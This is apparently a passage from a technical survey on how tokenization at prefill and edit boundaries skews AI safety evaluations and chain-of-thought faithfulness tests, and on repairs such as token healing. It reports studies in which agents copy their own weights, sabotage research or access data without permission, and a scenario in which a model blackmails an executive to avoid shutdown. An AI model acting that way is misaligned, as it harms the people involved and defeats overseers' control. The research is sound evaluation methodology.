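A boundary artifact could be a similar cue, since a split word or missing space stays visible in the text, but nobody has tested this. Opus 4.5 sometimes mentioned such errors, including missing spaces after full stops, when explaining why it had detected a prefill. A grading model found these mentions in only 2% of the explanations, and in 6.8% for prefills at the start of an answer. The study doesn't establish whether any of the errors arose where the prefill met the continuation.

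Non-canonical tokens disappear if the software sends the finished answer back as text before asking the model about tampering. They could still influence the model while it writes its continuation, which is when the researchers measured resistance.

When the researchers had Opus 4.5 write the insertions after seeing five of its own normal answers, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and 0% for the start of an answer, even though the instructions still asked for text that stopped mid-sentence. Stopping mid-sentence therefore seems to be a weak cue by itself, and most of the original detection probably came from style and content. However, the printed examples mostly end after a complete word, so this result is only weak evidence about riskier endings.

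Ending the prefill mid-sentence may even make resistance less sensitive to the forced boundary. In several of the printed examples, Opus 4.5 finished the inserted sentence before it reversed course, so the reversal came at a natural sentence boundary several tokens after the forced one.

### Continuing a misaligned transcript

Some safety tests show a model a transcript of an AI agent that has already begun to misbehave, and measure whether the model continues the misbehavior. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ran such a test with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents copying their own weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut off each transcript before one of the misaligned messages near the end and had the tested model write the next message.

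GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases, while Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, did so in about 58%. Few models openly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Opus 4.5 acknowledged this most often, in about 48% of cases.

The partial token problem should have little effect on these results, because the cut falls between complete messages and the model starts a new turn.

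Prefill awareness is a bigger concern here. When asked, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of the transcripts that the earlier messages were not its own. A model could therefore behave well because it recognises that the history was inserted, and might act differently if it had begun the misbehaviour itself. But the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had misbehaved like this by itself, so they could not measure a false positive rate to compare with the 88%, and the model may simply disown any bad behaviour.

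According to Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, Robert Kirk and colleagues later developed a similar test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026). The boundary risk in any such test depends on whether the transcript stops between messages or inside one. If it stops halfway through a command or a file path, the model has to continue from text that resembles code, where a cut after punctuation often falls inside a token. If the model then writes a broken command, it may appear to have abandoned the sabotage when it has only failed to finish a token.

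## Editing and truncating a chain of thought

A model can write reasoning that seems to explain its answer but didn't lead to it. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short, change a step or insert a new one, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote those steps. But an edit changes the tokens as well as the words, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original answer depended on the words.

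### How researchers intervene

Much of this work goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a chat model with 175 billion parameters, sampled 100 chains of thought per question, and split each chain into sentences, four on average. They then cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no reasoning at all, and compared the model's probabilities for the answer letters. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science tests, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

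This design largely avoids the boundary problem. After the shortened reasoning, the evaluator asks for the single most likely answer in a new user turn, and the model's reply always opens with the same words. The model never has to continue directly from the cut, and the boundary before the answer letter is the same wherever the cut falls.

Their second test is more exposed to token-boundary distortion. A base model writes a mistaken version of one sentence, and the chat model writes the rest of the reasoning from there. The researchers capped the mistaken sentence at 30 tokens, so a long one could stop partway through and leave the chat model to finish it. Mistakes changed the answer more than truncation did on all eight tasks. However, the chat model also had to write new reasoning after each mistake, which can change an answer by chance.

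Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure changes in probability instead of counting changed answers. They replace one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact in the same style, let the model write the remaining steps, and compute:

score = log P(original answer | original reasoning) − log P(original answer | edited reasoning)

The score is in nats. In a "static" variant, the researchers keep the original later steps instead of letting the model write new ones. In a truncation variant, they delete the step and everything after it.

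Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false restatements of the answer options at the start, middle or end of a model's reasoning. Some restatements moved each option to a different letter. A faithful model should either reject the false step and keep its conclusion, or accept it and change its conclusion to match. On a hard science test, QwQ-32B did one or the other in 40% of cases when the relabelling looked like ordinary reasoning, and in 69% when it looked like the model revising its own work.

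Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, keep the first 75% of a solution's tokens unedited, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. All five models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones on all four tests, so the researchers give reproducible answers more weight when voting across many samples.

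### Where tokenization can go wrong

| Place | What happens there | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the edit | The original text stops and the replacement begins | The two pieces would normally share a token |
| Right edge of the edit | The replacement stops, and the model or the original text continues | The boundary suppresses some continuations or leaves an odd token pair |
| Untouched text | Software encodes the rest of the reasoning again | The tokens may differ from those the model wrote |
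| Final cut | The reasoning stops and the answer, or a cue for it, begins | The boundary lowers the probability of some answers |

The right edge of an edit matters most when the model writes the next step, because the token boundary there directly affects the next token it generates. If the original text continues after the edit instead, the model only processes the boundary as context, which usually does less harm.

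Encoding the text again replaces any non-canonical tokens that the model wrote, even in passages nobody edited. This is easy to overlook because the characters stay the same. Such tokens are rare, but reasoning can be very long. In the experiments by Iwase and colleagues, average solution length ranged from about 3,300 to 39,800 tokens, depending on the model and test. At a hypothetical rate of one non-canonical token per 10,000, a 39,800-token solution would contain about four.

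Cutting a chain of thought at a place that looks natural can also create a bad boundary. Suppose a model writes "The trains meet at noon.", then two line breaks, then "So the trip takes three hours." A researcher wants to cut after the first sentence and let the model continue. The model's tokenizer has a single token for a full stop followed by two line breaks, so the first sentence ends in the token " noon" and then that combined token.

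| What the researcher keeps | Tokens after " noon" | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence up to its full stop | Full stop | A new paragraph becomes less likely |
| The same text, plus line breaks encoded separately | Full stop, then two line breaks | The model reads a token pair it hardly saw in training |
| The sentence and its line breaks, encoded together | Full stop with two line breaks | None, because the tokens match the original |

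Sentence-splitting programs often drop the whitespace between sentences, which produces the case in the top row. Splitting at paragraphs carries the same risk. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) divides reasoning at double line breaks, following the common convention that these separate a reasoning model's steps. The tokens then depend on whether the software restores the line breaks before encoding the text.

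The cut could affect the model's reasoning as well as its layout. Von Recum and colleagues found that short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", are central to how models recover from a bad step. If a model tends to put these at the start of a new paragraph, a lone full stop at the cut could make it less likely to express doubt about the preceding step. This is an inference from how the tokens work, not a measured result.

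Cutting by token count avoids the problem because the cut can't fall inside the combined token. The cut usually stays safe even if the software saves the shortened reasoning as text and encodes it again, since the beginning of a canonical BPE sequence is also canonical. The exceptions are tokenizers that look ahead, non-canonical tokens that the model wrote, and characters that take up several tokens. Some tokenizers split a rare Chinese character or an emoji into several tokens, and a cut between them leaves bytes that don't form valid text.

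### Edited and generated prefixes

*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes software that monitors a model's reasoning and edits passages that break a rule. In tests on cases of sudden hearing loss, the software raised the share of answers that followed the medical protocol from 25.1% to 83.5%. To support the method, the paper makes the general claim that after an edit, the distribution of future tokens is "identical" to the one the model would have had if it had generated the edited prefix itself.

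A language model keeps no separate record of who wrote its tokens. The software stores intermediate results to save time, but Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia recompute these from the first changed token. After an edit, the model is therefore in the same state as if it had generated the same token IDs itself, apart from tiny numerical differences.

The same text can lead to different next-token distributions when it is split into different tokens. Suppose a model with the toy tokenizer has written "hun" as the tokens "h" and "un", and the software corrects the word to "hug" by replacing "un" with "ug". The context then contains "h" and "ug", whereas a model that wrote "hug" itself would almost always use the single token "hug".

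*Answer Engineering* defines an edit as the concatenation of three token sequences: the tokens before the edit, the replacement, and the tokens after it. A non-canonical token pair can occur at either boundary of the replacement. In English, replacing whole words together with their leading spaces usually avoids this.

The left edge can also affect which edit the software makes. When several replacements are allowed, the software picks the one with the highest log-probability after the preceding tokens. A replacement that would normally merge with the last of those tokens gets a low score, even if it is the most natural wording.

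None of this undermines the hearing-loss result, which measures the answers the edited system gave. The distinction matters more when a researcher uses an edit to infer how a model would have behaved if it had reasoned differently.

### How a boundary penalty enters a truncation score

Suppose the boundary before the answer lowers the answer's log-probability by some number of nats, called the penalty. The penalty can differ between the full and the truncated reasoning, and the difference goes straight into the score:

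measured score = true score + penalty after truncated reasoning − penalty after full reasoning

In the invented example below, the answer has a true probability of 80% after the full reasoning and 72% after the truncated reasoning.

| Penalty | Measured after full reasoning | Measured after truncated reasoning | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 72% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 nats after both | 59% | 53% | 0.11 |
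| 0.3 nats after truncated reasoning only | 80% | 53% | 0.41 |
| 0.3 nats after full reasoning only | 59% | 72% | −0.19 |

Putting the same answer cue after every version of the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, helps because a penalty that is equal across versions cancels out. If the penalty differs between versions, it can nearly quadruple the score or make it negative, which makes deleting the reasoning seem to help.

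This matters more when the true effect is small. Before any training to improve faithfulness, the three models in *LIFT* had average truncation scores between 0.15 and 0.21 nats on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the scores ranged from 2.54 to 3.95 nats. An extra 0.3 nats would more than double every StrategyQA score but raise the GSM8K scores by only 8% to 12%.

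The static scores on StrategyQA were even smaller, from 0.03 to 0.07 nats. The median token split that Wolf and colleagues tested raised the loss by 0.11 nats. They used a different model and scored a fixed continuation instead of a final answer, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a single token split could shift the score by as much as the effect under study.

Comparisons between scores produced with the same software are more reliable than the individual scores. Mistral 7B's main score on StrategyQA rose from 0.07 to 0.72 after training. If token-boundary effects lowered both scores by the same amount, they would not change the size of that gain.

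Comparisons between steps are less reliable because steps end in different ways. In a truncation test, deleting a step puts the answer or its cue right after the previous step. If that previous step ended in a colon, the penalty might be larger than after a full stop, which would make the deleted step look more important than it was.

### Content, off-policy text and tokenization

An edit can change the answer for at least three reasons. The new content may lead to a different conclusion, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The edit may also be off-policy, so the model reacts to a style or line of thought it would not have produced there, and sometimes recognises it as text it did not write. Finally, the edit may have changed the tokens in ways unrelated to its meaning.

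*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gives the clearest evidence on off-policy text. In one scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the model sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in another sample. For comparison, they also had the model generate many sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

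The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model itself had written at that point had much larger effects, and those with certain meanings eliminated blackmail entirely. The model's own sentences also affected the following text more often.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect on the following text |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% |
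| Same model, different sample | 27.6% |
| Same model, written at that point | 11.4% |

Odd tokens inside the inserted sentences probably don't explain this gap, because sentences from the same model should already suit its tokenizer, yet they failed about as often as sentences from other models. Token boundaries at the edges of the sentences are harder to rule out. A sentence that the model writes at a given point starts at a boundary the model itself generated, while the other three kinds have to be joined to the text before them.

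A boundary effect would not easily explain another result in the same paper. The researchers gave a model a hint about the answer, then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time. As they added sentences, the model chose the hinted answer more often, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A boundary penalty depends on how each sentence ends, so it should produce irregular jumps instead of a steady rise.

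Paraphrasing a chain of thought is an imperfect way to measure the effect of off-policy text, because a change meant to affect only the wording can also remove something the model relies on. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing made little difference to performance. In a study of nine newer reasoning models, von Recum and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy and removed many of the expressions of doubt.

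Their other edits were much cruder. In one, they inserted random characters into a step until it was unreadable, which would also have scrambled its tokens. The models usually still reached the right answer, though the noise could more than triple the length of their reasoning. The study used only problems that the models could solve reliably. On such problems, a few odd tokens are therefore unlikely to ruin a long solution. They could still matter when the model is nearly undecided or when the researcher measures small changes in probability.

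### The null edit

A null edit shows how much of an effect comes from the editing procedure. The researcher cuts the reasoning where the real edit will go, puts the original text back with the same software, and measures the result the same way. Because the text hasn't changed, any effect beyond random variation must come from the procedure.

Random variation can change many of a model's answers when it continues from a truncated chain of thought. Iwase and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-120B's solutions at 75% on science olympiad problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The model reached the same answer again in only 66% of cases where it had been right and 22% where it had been wrong. If a researcher inserted a step at the same point and a third of the correct answers changed, that would not show an effect, because about as many change without the inserted step.

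A full set of controls adds one difference at a time. The percentages here are invented.

| Condition | Same final answer | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the original token IDs | 90% | |
| Null edit | 87% | Tokenization |
| Same meaning in someone else's words | 80% | Off-policy text |
| Real edit | 55% | Content |

Without the controls, the researcher might attribute the full 45% rate of changed answers to the new content, when it accounts for only 25 points. The subtraction is approximate because the causes can interact and no paraphrase keeps the meaning perfectly.

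*Thought Branches* uses a resampling method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which a model rewrites a sentence many times and the researchers keep only the versions whose meaning differs from the original. The model usually replaces some kinds of sentence, such as calculations, with another of the same kind. The discarded versions could serve as another control, showing how much the answer varies when the model writes a new sentence with nearly the same content.

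Detecting small tokenization effects requires many samples. To distinguish 90% from 87% by two standard errors, a researcher needs about 900 continuations per condition. Always taking the most likely token, as Xiong and colleagues did, removes the random variation, so if a null edit changes the answer, the likely cause is the tokens or numerical noise. But one flipped token can redirect a chain of thought, so a researcher still needs many problems to estimate how often this happens.

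A null edit can also miss a problem in the real edit. If the original sentence ends in a full stop and the replacement ends in a colon, putting the original back tests only the boundary after the full stop. The replacement should therefore begin and end with the same characters as the text it replaces, including spaces and line breaks. If that isn't possible, the researcher can run a null edit on another step in the same reasoning that ends like the replacement.

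## Token healing and exact conditioning

A null edit can reveal that a token boundary has distorted a result, but it doesn't fix the problem. The simplest fix is to end the prefill earlier, where the tokenizer would put a boundary anyway. This changes the test, because the model may not write the characters the evaluator removed. Token healing and exact conditioning keep every character of the prefill and change only the tokens at its end.

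### Token healing

Lundberg and Ribeiro's post in the Guidance documentation presents token healing as a small addition to ordinary sampling:

1. Encode the prefill.
2. Remove its last token and note the characters in it.
3. Let the model choose the next token, but only from tokens that begin with those characters.
4. Continue as usual.

In step 3, the software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

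When the prefill is a link cut off after "http:", healing removes the final colon token and restricts StableLM's next token to the 34 in its vocabulary that begin with a colon. StableLM generates "://" and completes the link as "http://man7now.com/announce/", a well-formed address. The "://" token includes the prefill's colon, so the text of the prefill stays the same but its last token changes.

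Token healing also fixes GPT-2's completion of the proverb about the blind. It removes the lone space at the end of the prefill, and GPT-2's most likely token beginning with a space is " one", as it was without the trailing space.

### When one token is not enough

GPT-2 encodes the end of "Hello, worl" as " wor" and "l". Token healing removes only the "l". Vieira and colleagues point out that the most likely token after " wor" that begins with "l" is "l" itself. The model therefore still writes "worlwide". To write the single token " world", it would have to replace both " wor" and "l".

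Phan and colleagues found a similar failure in code. A prefill stopped after "colla" in a variable name containing "collatz". CodeLlama's tokenizer encodes "colla" as "col" and "la", but "collatz" as "coll" and "atz". Token healing removed "la" and left "col", which is not the first token of "collatz", and the model wrote "collapse".

For an ideal model, healing gives the right distribution if all canonical coverings of the prefill share every token except the last. This condition usually holds when a prefill ends in a space, a colon or a full stop after an English word, because pretokenization separates that character from the word before it. It often fails when a prefill ends inside a word.

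One response is to back up further, by several tokens, until reaching a valid boundary, as Gautier Dagan, Gabriele Synnaeve and Baptiste Rozière do in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024). Healing made almost no difference on their coding tests with the Llama and GPT-4 tokenizers. But without it, a model using an experimental tokenizer whose tokens can contain spaces and line breaks along with letters mostly failed to produce valid code.

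Athiwaratkun and colleagues call their version token alignment. It removes a set number of tokens from the end of the prompt, and the model regenerates the removed text over one or more steps. At each step, the next token must either be a prefix of the remaining text or start with all of it. With "Hello, worl", removing two tokens leaves " worl" to regenerate, so the model can choose " world" in the first step.

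On prompts that stopped inside a word, token alignment raised StarCoder's pass rate from 30% to 57% for Python and from 31% to 49% for JavaScript. Scores on control prompts, which ended after a complete word, changed by only about one point. The method added only 3 to 7 milliseconds on average because the software indexes the vocabulary in advance.

The researchers also gave LLaMA 7B questions and the beginning of each answer, cut off inside a word. The model completed 12% of the answers exactly without alignment and 40% with it.

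### Why backing up further can backfire

Token alignment checks only whether each new token matches the text, so it can lead the model to generate a token sequence that the tokenizer never produces. An example from Phan and colleagues also works in the two-letter language, where the tokenizer always merges an A and a following B into AB.

Suppose the prefill is "AB" and the software backs up to the start of the text. The first token can be A, which matches the beginning of the prefill, or AB, which covers all of it. Both have probability 1/4, so after rescaling the software samples each half of the time. If it samples A, the next token has to be B, which an ideal model never writes after A. Half of the samples therefore begin with a token sequence that should have probability zero.

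Hayase and colleagues measured this tradeoff by cutting documents at random character positions and having models predict the next character. They compared token alignment with their exact method, ByteSampler.

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Back up one token (healing) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Back up two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Back up four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
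| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Backing up one token brought most of the improvement. Accuracy was slightly lower with four tokens than with two, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that the longer rewrites often split the text in non-standard ways.

### Exact conditioning

Exact conditioning means sampling from the model given the text of the prefill, over all the valid ways tokens could cover it. The most direct method is rejection sampling, which generates complete texts from the beginning and keeps only those that start with the prefill. These texts have exactly the right distribution, but the model would almost never produce one if the prefill is long.

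Vieira and colleagues prove that a much faster procedure gives the same result. The procedure lists the coverings of the prefill, samples one in proportion to its probability, and lets the model continue from there as usual.

In the two-letter language, the tokens A and AB both cover the prefill "A" and are equally likely, so the software picks each half of the time. The next letter is B if it picks AB and always A if it picks A, so B follows the prefill with probability 1/2, which is correct. Token healing gives the same answer here because each covering is a single token.

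Hayase and colleagues arrange the canonical coverings of the prefill in a covering tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one covering. To sample a continuation, the software takes four steps:

1. Build the tree for the prefill.
2. Multiply the token probabilities along each path to get a score for each leaf.
3. Divide each score by the total and draw one leaf at random.
4. Put that leaf's tokens in the context and continue with ordinary sampling.

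The toy tokenizer from the first section shows why the tree can succeed where healing fails. The prefill "hu" has these coverings:

| Covering | Canonical | Available to healing |
|---|---|---|
| h, u | Yes | Yes |
| h, ug | No, the tokenizer produces hug | Yes |
| h, un | Yes | Yes |
| hug | Yes | No |

In the toy corpus, the only words that begin with "hu" are "hug" and "hugs", and both start with the token "hug". An ideal model therefore assigns all the probability to the leaf "hug". Token healing can't reach that leaf because it removes only the "u" and keeps the "h" token.

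The tree stays small even for a long prefill. Each BPE token depends on only a limited amount of the text after it, so all canonical coverings begin with the same tokens and differ only near the end. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is enough to score every leaf attached to the same node.

In a chat transcript, the tree cannot extend back into the user's turn, because no ordinary token can cross a special token. Hayase and colleagues' software therefore starts a new tree after each special token. Phan and colleagues also show how to hold chosen tokens fixed and sum only over coverings that begin with them. A researcher editing a chain of thought could use this to keep the model's original tokens and correct for the token boundary only at the end of the edit.

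The tree can also correct the scores of fixed answers. The evaluator builds one tree for the question and another for the question followed by the candidate answer, then divides the second tree's total probability by the first's. The result includes coverings that run past the end of the answer, which ordinary scoring leaves out.

### Coverage and cost of the exact methods

Vieira and colleagues define coverings without requiring them to be canonical. GPT-2 has 36,608 token sequences that cover "Hello, worl", and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In practice, they use an approximation called beam summing, which keeps only a limited number of the most likely candidates as it works through the text.

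Phan and colleagues reduce the search by working backwards from the end of the prefill. For each possible start of the last token, their algorithm finds every vocabulary entry that begins with the remaining characters. It encodes the preceding text normally and discards non-canonical combinations.

This shortcut assumes that the beginning of a canonical sequence is always canonical. Tokenizers that look ahead can break that assumption, as OLMo 2's tokenizer does when two spaces come before a 0. ByteSampler handles such tokenizers by keeping extra branches until later text determines the split.

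Hayase and colleagues compared how much computation the exact methods need on 10,000 random 100-character excerpts, about 80% of which ended inside a word. Ordinary encoding needed an average of 23.5 tokens per excerpt.

| Method | Tokenizers supported | Extra tokens for the model to process |
|---|---|---|
| Full covering (Vieira and colleagues) | Any | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues, without caching | SentencePiece BPE, such as Llama 2's | 49.5 |
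| Phan and colleagues, with caching | SentencePiece BPE, such as Llama 2's | 2.1 |
| ByteSampler | Hugging Face byte-level BPE, such as Llama 3's | 0.72 |

The first figure is an estimate, since no computer could process that many tokens. Caching helps because many candidate sequences begin with the same tokens, so the software can reuse the intermediate results for those tokens.

Hayase and colleagues tested ByteSampler's trees with tokenizers from many model families, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo and GPT-OSS. ByteSampler does not support the tokenizers of Gemma 1 to 3 or Kimi K2.

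Beam summing can be as accurate as ByteSampler but is slower. Hayase and colleagues ran both methods with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 excerpts from OLMo 2's training data. With a beam of three candidates, beam summing matched ByteSampler's prediction loss but processed 118 bytes per second, compared with ByteSampler's 620. It also failed on 1.5% of the excerpts because none of its remaining candidates could continue the text. With a beam of one, it failed on about a quarter of them.

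Repairing the boundary once adds almost no time. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.85 seconds to generate 512 bytes with ordinary sampling and 2.84 seconds with ByteSampler's repair. Applying the method to every byte took 13.7 seconds, but repairing the end of a prefill doesn't require that, because once the software has drawn a leaf, the model's ordinary sampling determines every later boundary.

### What "exact" leaves out

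Phan et al. and Hayase et al. call their methods exact even though the methods ignore most non-canonical sequences. This makes no difference for an ideal model, which assigns those sequences zero probability. Real models assign them a small probability, but including them all would again require exponential computation.

For example, one of GPT-2's coverings of "Hello, worl" splits "Hello" into "Hell" and "o" and ends with " world". It has about 0.002% of the total probability, and a tree of canonical sequences leaves it out.

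Researchers disagree about how much total probability the omitted sequences have. Hayase and colleagues cite one study that found the share negligible and two later ones that found it was not. When they blocked non-canonical next tokens in OLMo 2, they found only a tiny change in prediction loss. The omission may matter more when the prefill already contains odd tokens, since these make a model more likely to write others.

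Sampling settings also affect what an exact method reproduces. Many evaluations always take the most likely option, or use a temperature that makes likely options even more likely. Applying either rule to tokens can give different results from applying it to bytes. On a code completion test, ByteSampler solved 79.0% of problems with a temperature of 0.7 applied to tokens, and 81.0% with the same temperature applied to bytes. An evaluator who wants to match a model's ordinary behaviour should apply the setting to tokens, including when drawing a leaf.

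### Direct comparisons

Xu and colleagues compared healing and ByteSampler on their repeat-after-me task. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B correctly completed the split token.

| Condition | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill ends inside a token, no repair | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Same prefill with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Same prefill with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |
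| Prefill ends just before that token | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |

Both repairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. ByteSampler could do better than the shorter prefill in the last row because it kept the extra characters, which gave the model more of the right answer.

In German, healing scored lower than ending the prefill at the earlier token boundary by 6.3 points for Qwen3-32B, 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 for OLMo 2 7B, but 1.7 points higher for Mistral Nemo. ByteSampler scored 100% with all four models.

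One possible reason is that healing can exclude the correct first token, as with the German word " Eigelb" (egg yolk), which the tokenizer encodes as " E", "igel" and "b". If it encodes the prefill " Ei" as a single token, healing removes that token and requires the next one to begin with " Ei", which rules out " E". The covering tree includes " E" followed by "igel", so it can produce the usual tokenization.

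The advantage of exact conditioning on code depended on the test. In one test, Phan and colleagues had CodeLlama 7B fill gaps in programs, using prompts that ended with the code before the gap. The model solved 45.0% of the problems with ordinary sampling and 63.9% with exact conditioning. With token healing or token alignment, it solved about 63%.

Hayase and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model only the code before the gap and had it write the rest. Ordinary sampling solved 56.5% of the problems, token healing 71.6%, the best version of token alignment 74.1%, and ByteSampler 82.4%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which difference caused the larger gap in results.

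None of these tests covers refusals or edited reasoning, so a perfect score at completing split tokens doesn't show how a repair would change a prefill attack's success rate or the conclusion a model reaches after an edit.

An evaluator could measure this by running the same prefill with ordinary sampling and with exact conditioning. The text would be identical, so any difference beyond random variation would come from the tokens. In the earlier invented example, where most refusals start a new paragraph after the prefill's full stop, ordinary sampling gave a compliance rate of 94%. With an ideal model, exact conditioning would give the true rate of 60%.

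### Splitting tokens during training

Developers can also reduce the problem during training, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3 by randomly splitting some combined tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps this strategy. Neither the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* nor the account of the training data in *DeepSeek-V4* includes an ablation comparing the model with one trained without the splitting.

Phan and colleagues tested random splitting on a small scale. They generated text in which another A follows an A 60% of the time, and used a tokenizer that merges AA. During training, they encoded half of the sequences with the merged token and half with single letters only.

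After the tokens B and A, the trained model gave another A a probability of 43%. This is much better than zero, the value without any splitting, but still below 60%. The formula for DeepSeek's colon tokens gives the same result:

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43%

Earlier tokens also affected the prediction. If the context already contained the merged token AA, the model could infer which encoding was in use, and after a separate A it gave B a probability of 99%. Summing over the coverings of the text "BA" instead gave a probability close to the correct 60%.

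Token healing can remove the bias that random splitting leaves behind. In the earlier example with 10% of the combined tokens split, ordinary sampling gave a line break after the colon 47% of the time instead of 90%. At the colon's position, the combined token has a probability of 81% and the separate colon 19%, including 9 points in which a line break follows. Healing samples from both tokens, so a line break follows the colon 81% + 9% = 90% of the time.

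Consistency training varies the tokens of the user's instruction, while randomly splitting training text also changes what the model learns to write. Xu and colleagues warn that random splitting makes encoding less efficient and can spread a string's probability over many token sequences. They recommend training with the usual fixed tokenization and repairing the boundary when the model runs.

### What each repair needs

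| Repair | Requirements | Keeps the prefill's text |
|---|---|---|
| End the prefill earlier | The tokenizer, or a known safe boundary | No |
| Token healing | The tokenizer and control over the next token | Yes |
| Token alignment | The same control over several tokens | Yes |
| Rejection sampling from an earlier boundary | Many samples | Yes |
| Covering tree | Token input and full next-token probabilities | Yes |
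| Random splitting in training | Control over training | Yes |

Healing and alignment need access to the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, or a server that can restrict them. Some servers offer constrained decoding, which forces the output to match a pattern. An evaluator could shorten the prefill and require the output to begin with the removed characters. However, the server might let the model spell those characters with several short tokens, which can cause the same bias as token alignment.

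Building a covering tree requires the probabilities of several token sequences, including low-ranked tokens that a server may not report. This usually means running an open-weight model on local hardware.

Rejection sampling can work through an interface that returns only text. The evaluator cuts the prefill back to the last safe boundary, samples many continuations, and keeps those that begin with the removed characters. Phan and colleagues recommend rejection sampling as the unbiased alternative to token alignment. If the model writes the removed characters 5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 20 attempts for each continuation kept, but can stop a failed attempt after a few tokens. The method becomes impractical when the model would almost never write the removed text.

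According to its documentation, Guidance turns on token healing by default for models it runs through Hugging Face's Transformers library. Vieira and colleagues released their method as a package called genlm-bytes and ran their experiments with vLLM, a program for serving models efficiently. Transformers and vLLM may not repair token boundaries when used without these packages.

Two evaluators can therefore give the same model the same prefill and get different results because only one of them uses software that heals the boundary. A quick check is to prompt the model with a familiar phrase, with and without a trailing space, always taking the most likely token. If the added space changes the words that follow, the software probably isn't healing the boundary.

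## Checking tokenization and preserving token IDs

The trailing-space check shows only whether software repairs one common prefill ending. To find out whether a particular prefill is safe, an evaluator has to examine its tokens. The evaluator can do this in three ways, and each can miss a fault that another would catch.

### Three tests

The round-trip check decodes a whole token sequence T into text and encodes that text again. T is canonical if this returns the same tokens, that is, if encode(decode(T)) = T. The check finds the non-canonical tokens that appear when software joins token IDs or copies them from a model's output.

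The pairwise test makes the same comparison on two neighbouring tokens at a time. With BPE, an evaluator joining two canonical pieces only has to test the pair where they meet. With Unigram and WordPiece, the evaluator still has to run the round trip on the whole sequence.

Pretokenization can cause errors in the pairwise test even with BPE. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer uses a single token for the two line breaks after "Hi,". If the letter "I" follows the line breaks, the tokenizer uses two separate line-break tokens. That pair of tokens is therefore canonical when "I" follows but non-canonical when the text ends at the line breaks. Vieira and colleagues added a list of such exceptions to their test, so it occasionally accepts a non-canonical pair.

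To check whether a forced boundary is safe, the joint test encodes the prefill and continuation both together and separately, then compares the tokens. It correctly rejects the GPT-2 example, where the prefill ends in two line breaks and the continuation is "I", because the full text is encoded with different tokens before the boundary.

The toy tokenizer shows how the results can differ:

| Prefill and continuation | Round trip on the prefill | Pairwise test at the end of the prefill | Joint test |
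|---|---|---|---|
| "hug" encoded as text, then "s" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "hu" encoded as text, then "gs" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The tokens h, ug joined by hand, then "s" | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the last row, the joint test passes because it encodes the text "hug" afresh and doesn't check the hand-joined tokens. An evaluator who works with token IDs therefore needs the round-trip test as well.

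The middle row shows the more common problem, a bad ending, which the round trip on a prefill can't detect. A freshly encoded prefill always passes, whatever its last character is, because if T = encode(prefill), decoding T returns the prefill and encoding the prefill returns T. "Hello wor" passes, and so does the proverb with a trailing space.

A round-trip check on the finished transcript detects the boundary problem only if the model has written the continuation that the boundary makes less likely. If OLMo 2 writes "ld" after "Hello wor", the transcript fails the check. Usually the model writes something else, such as "l" and a comma, and the transcript can then pass even though the boundary has changed the answer.

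### Why canonical-only generation makes a bad ending worse

Software can also enforce canonical tokens while the model writes, a method Chatzi and colleagues call canonical generation. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would make the sequence non-canonical, then rescales the remaining probabilities. They proposed it so that customers who receive the same text from a model always pay for the same number of tokens.

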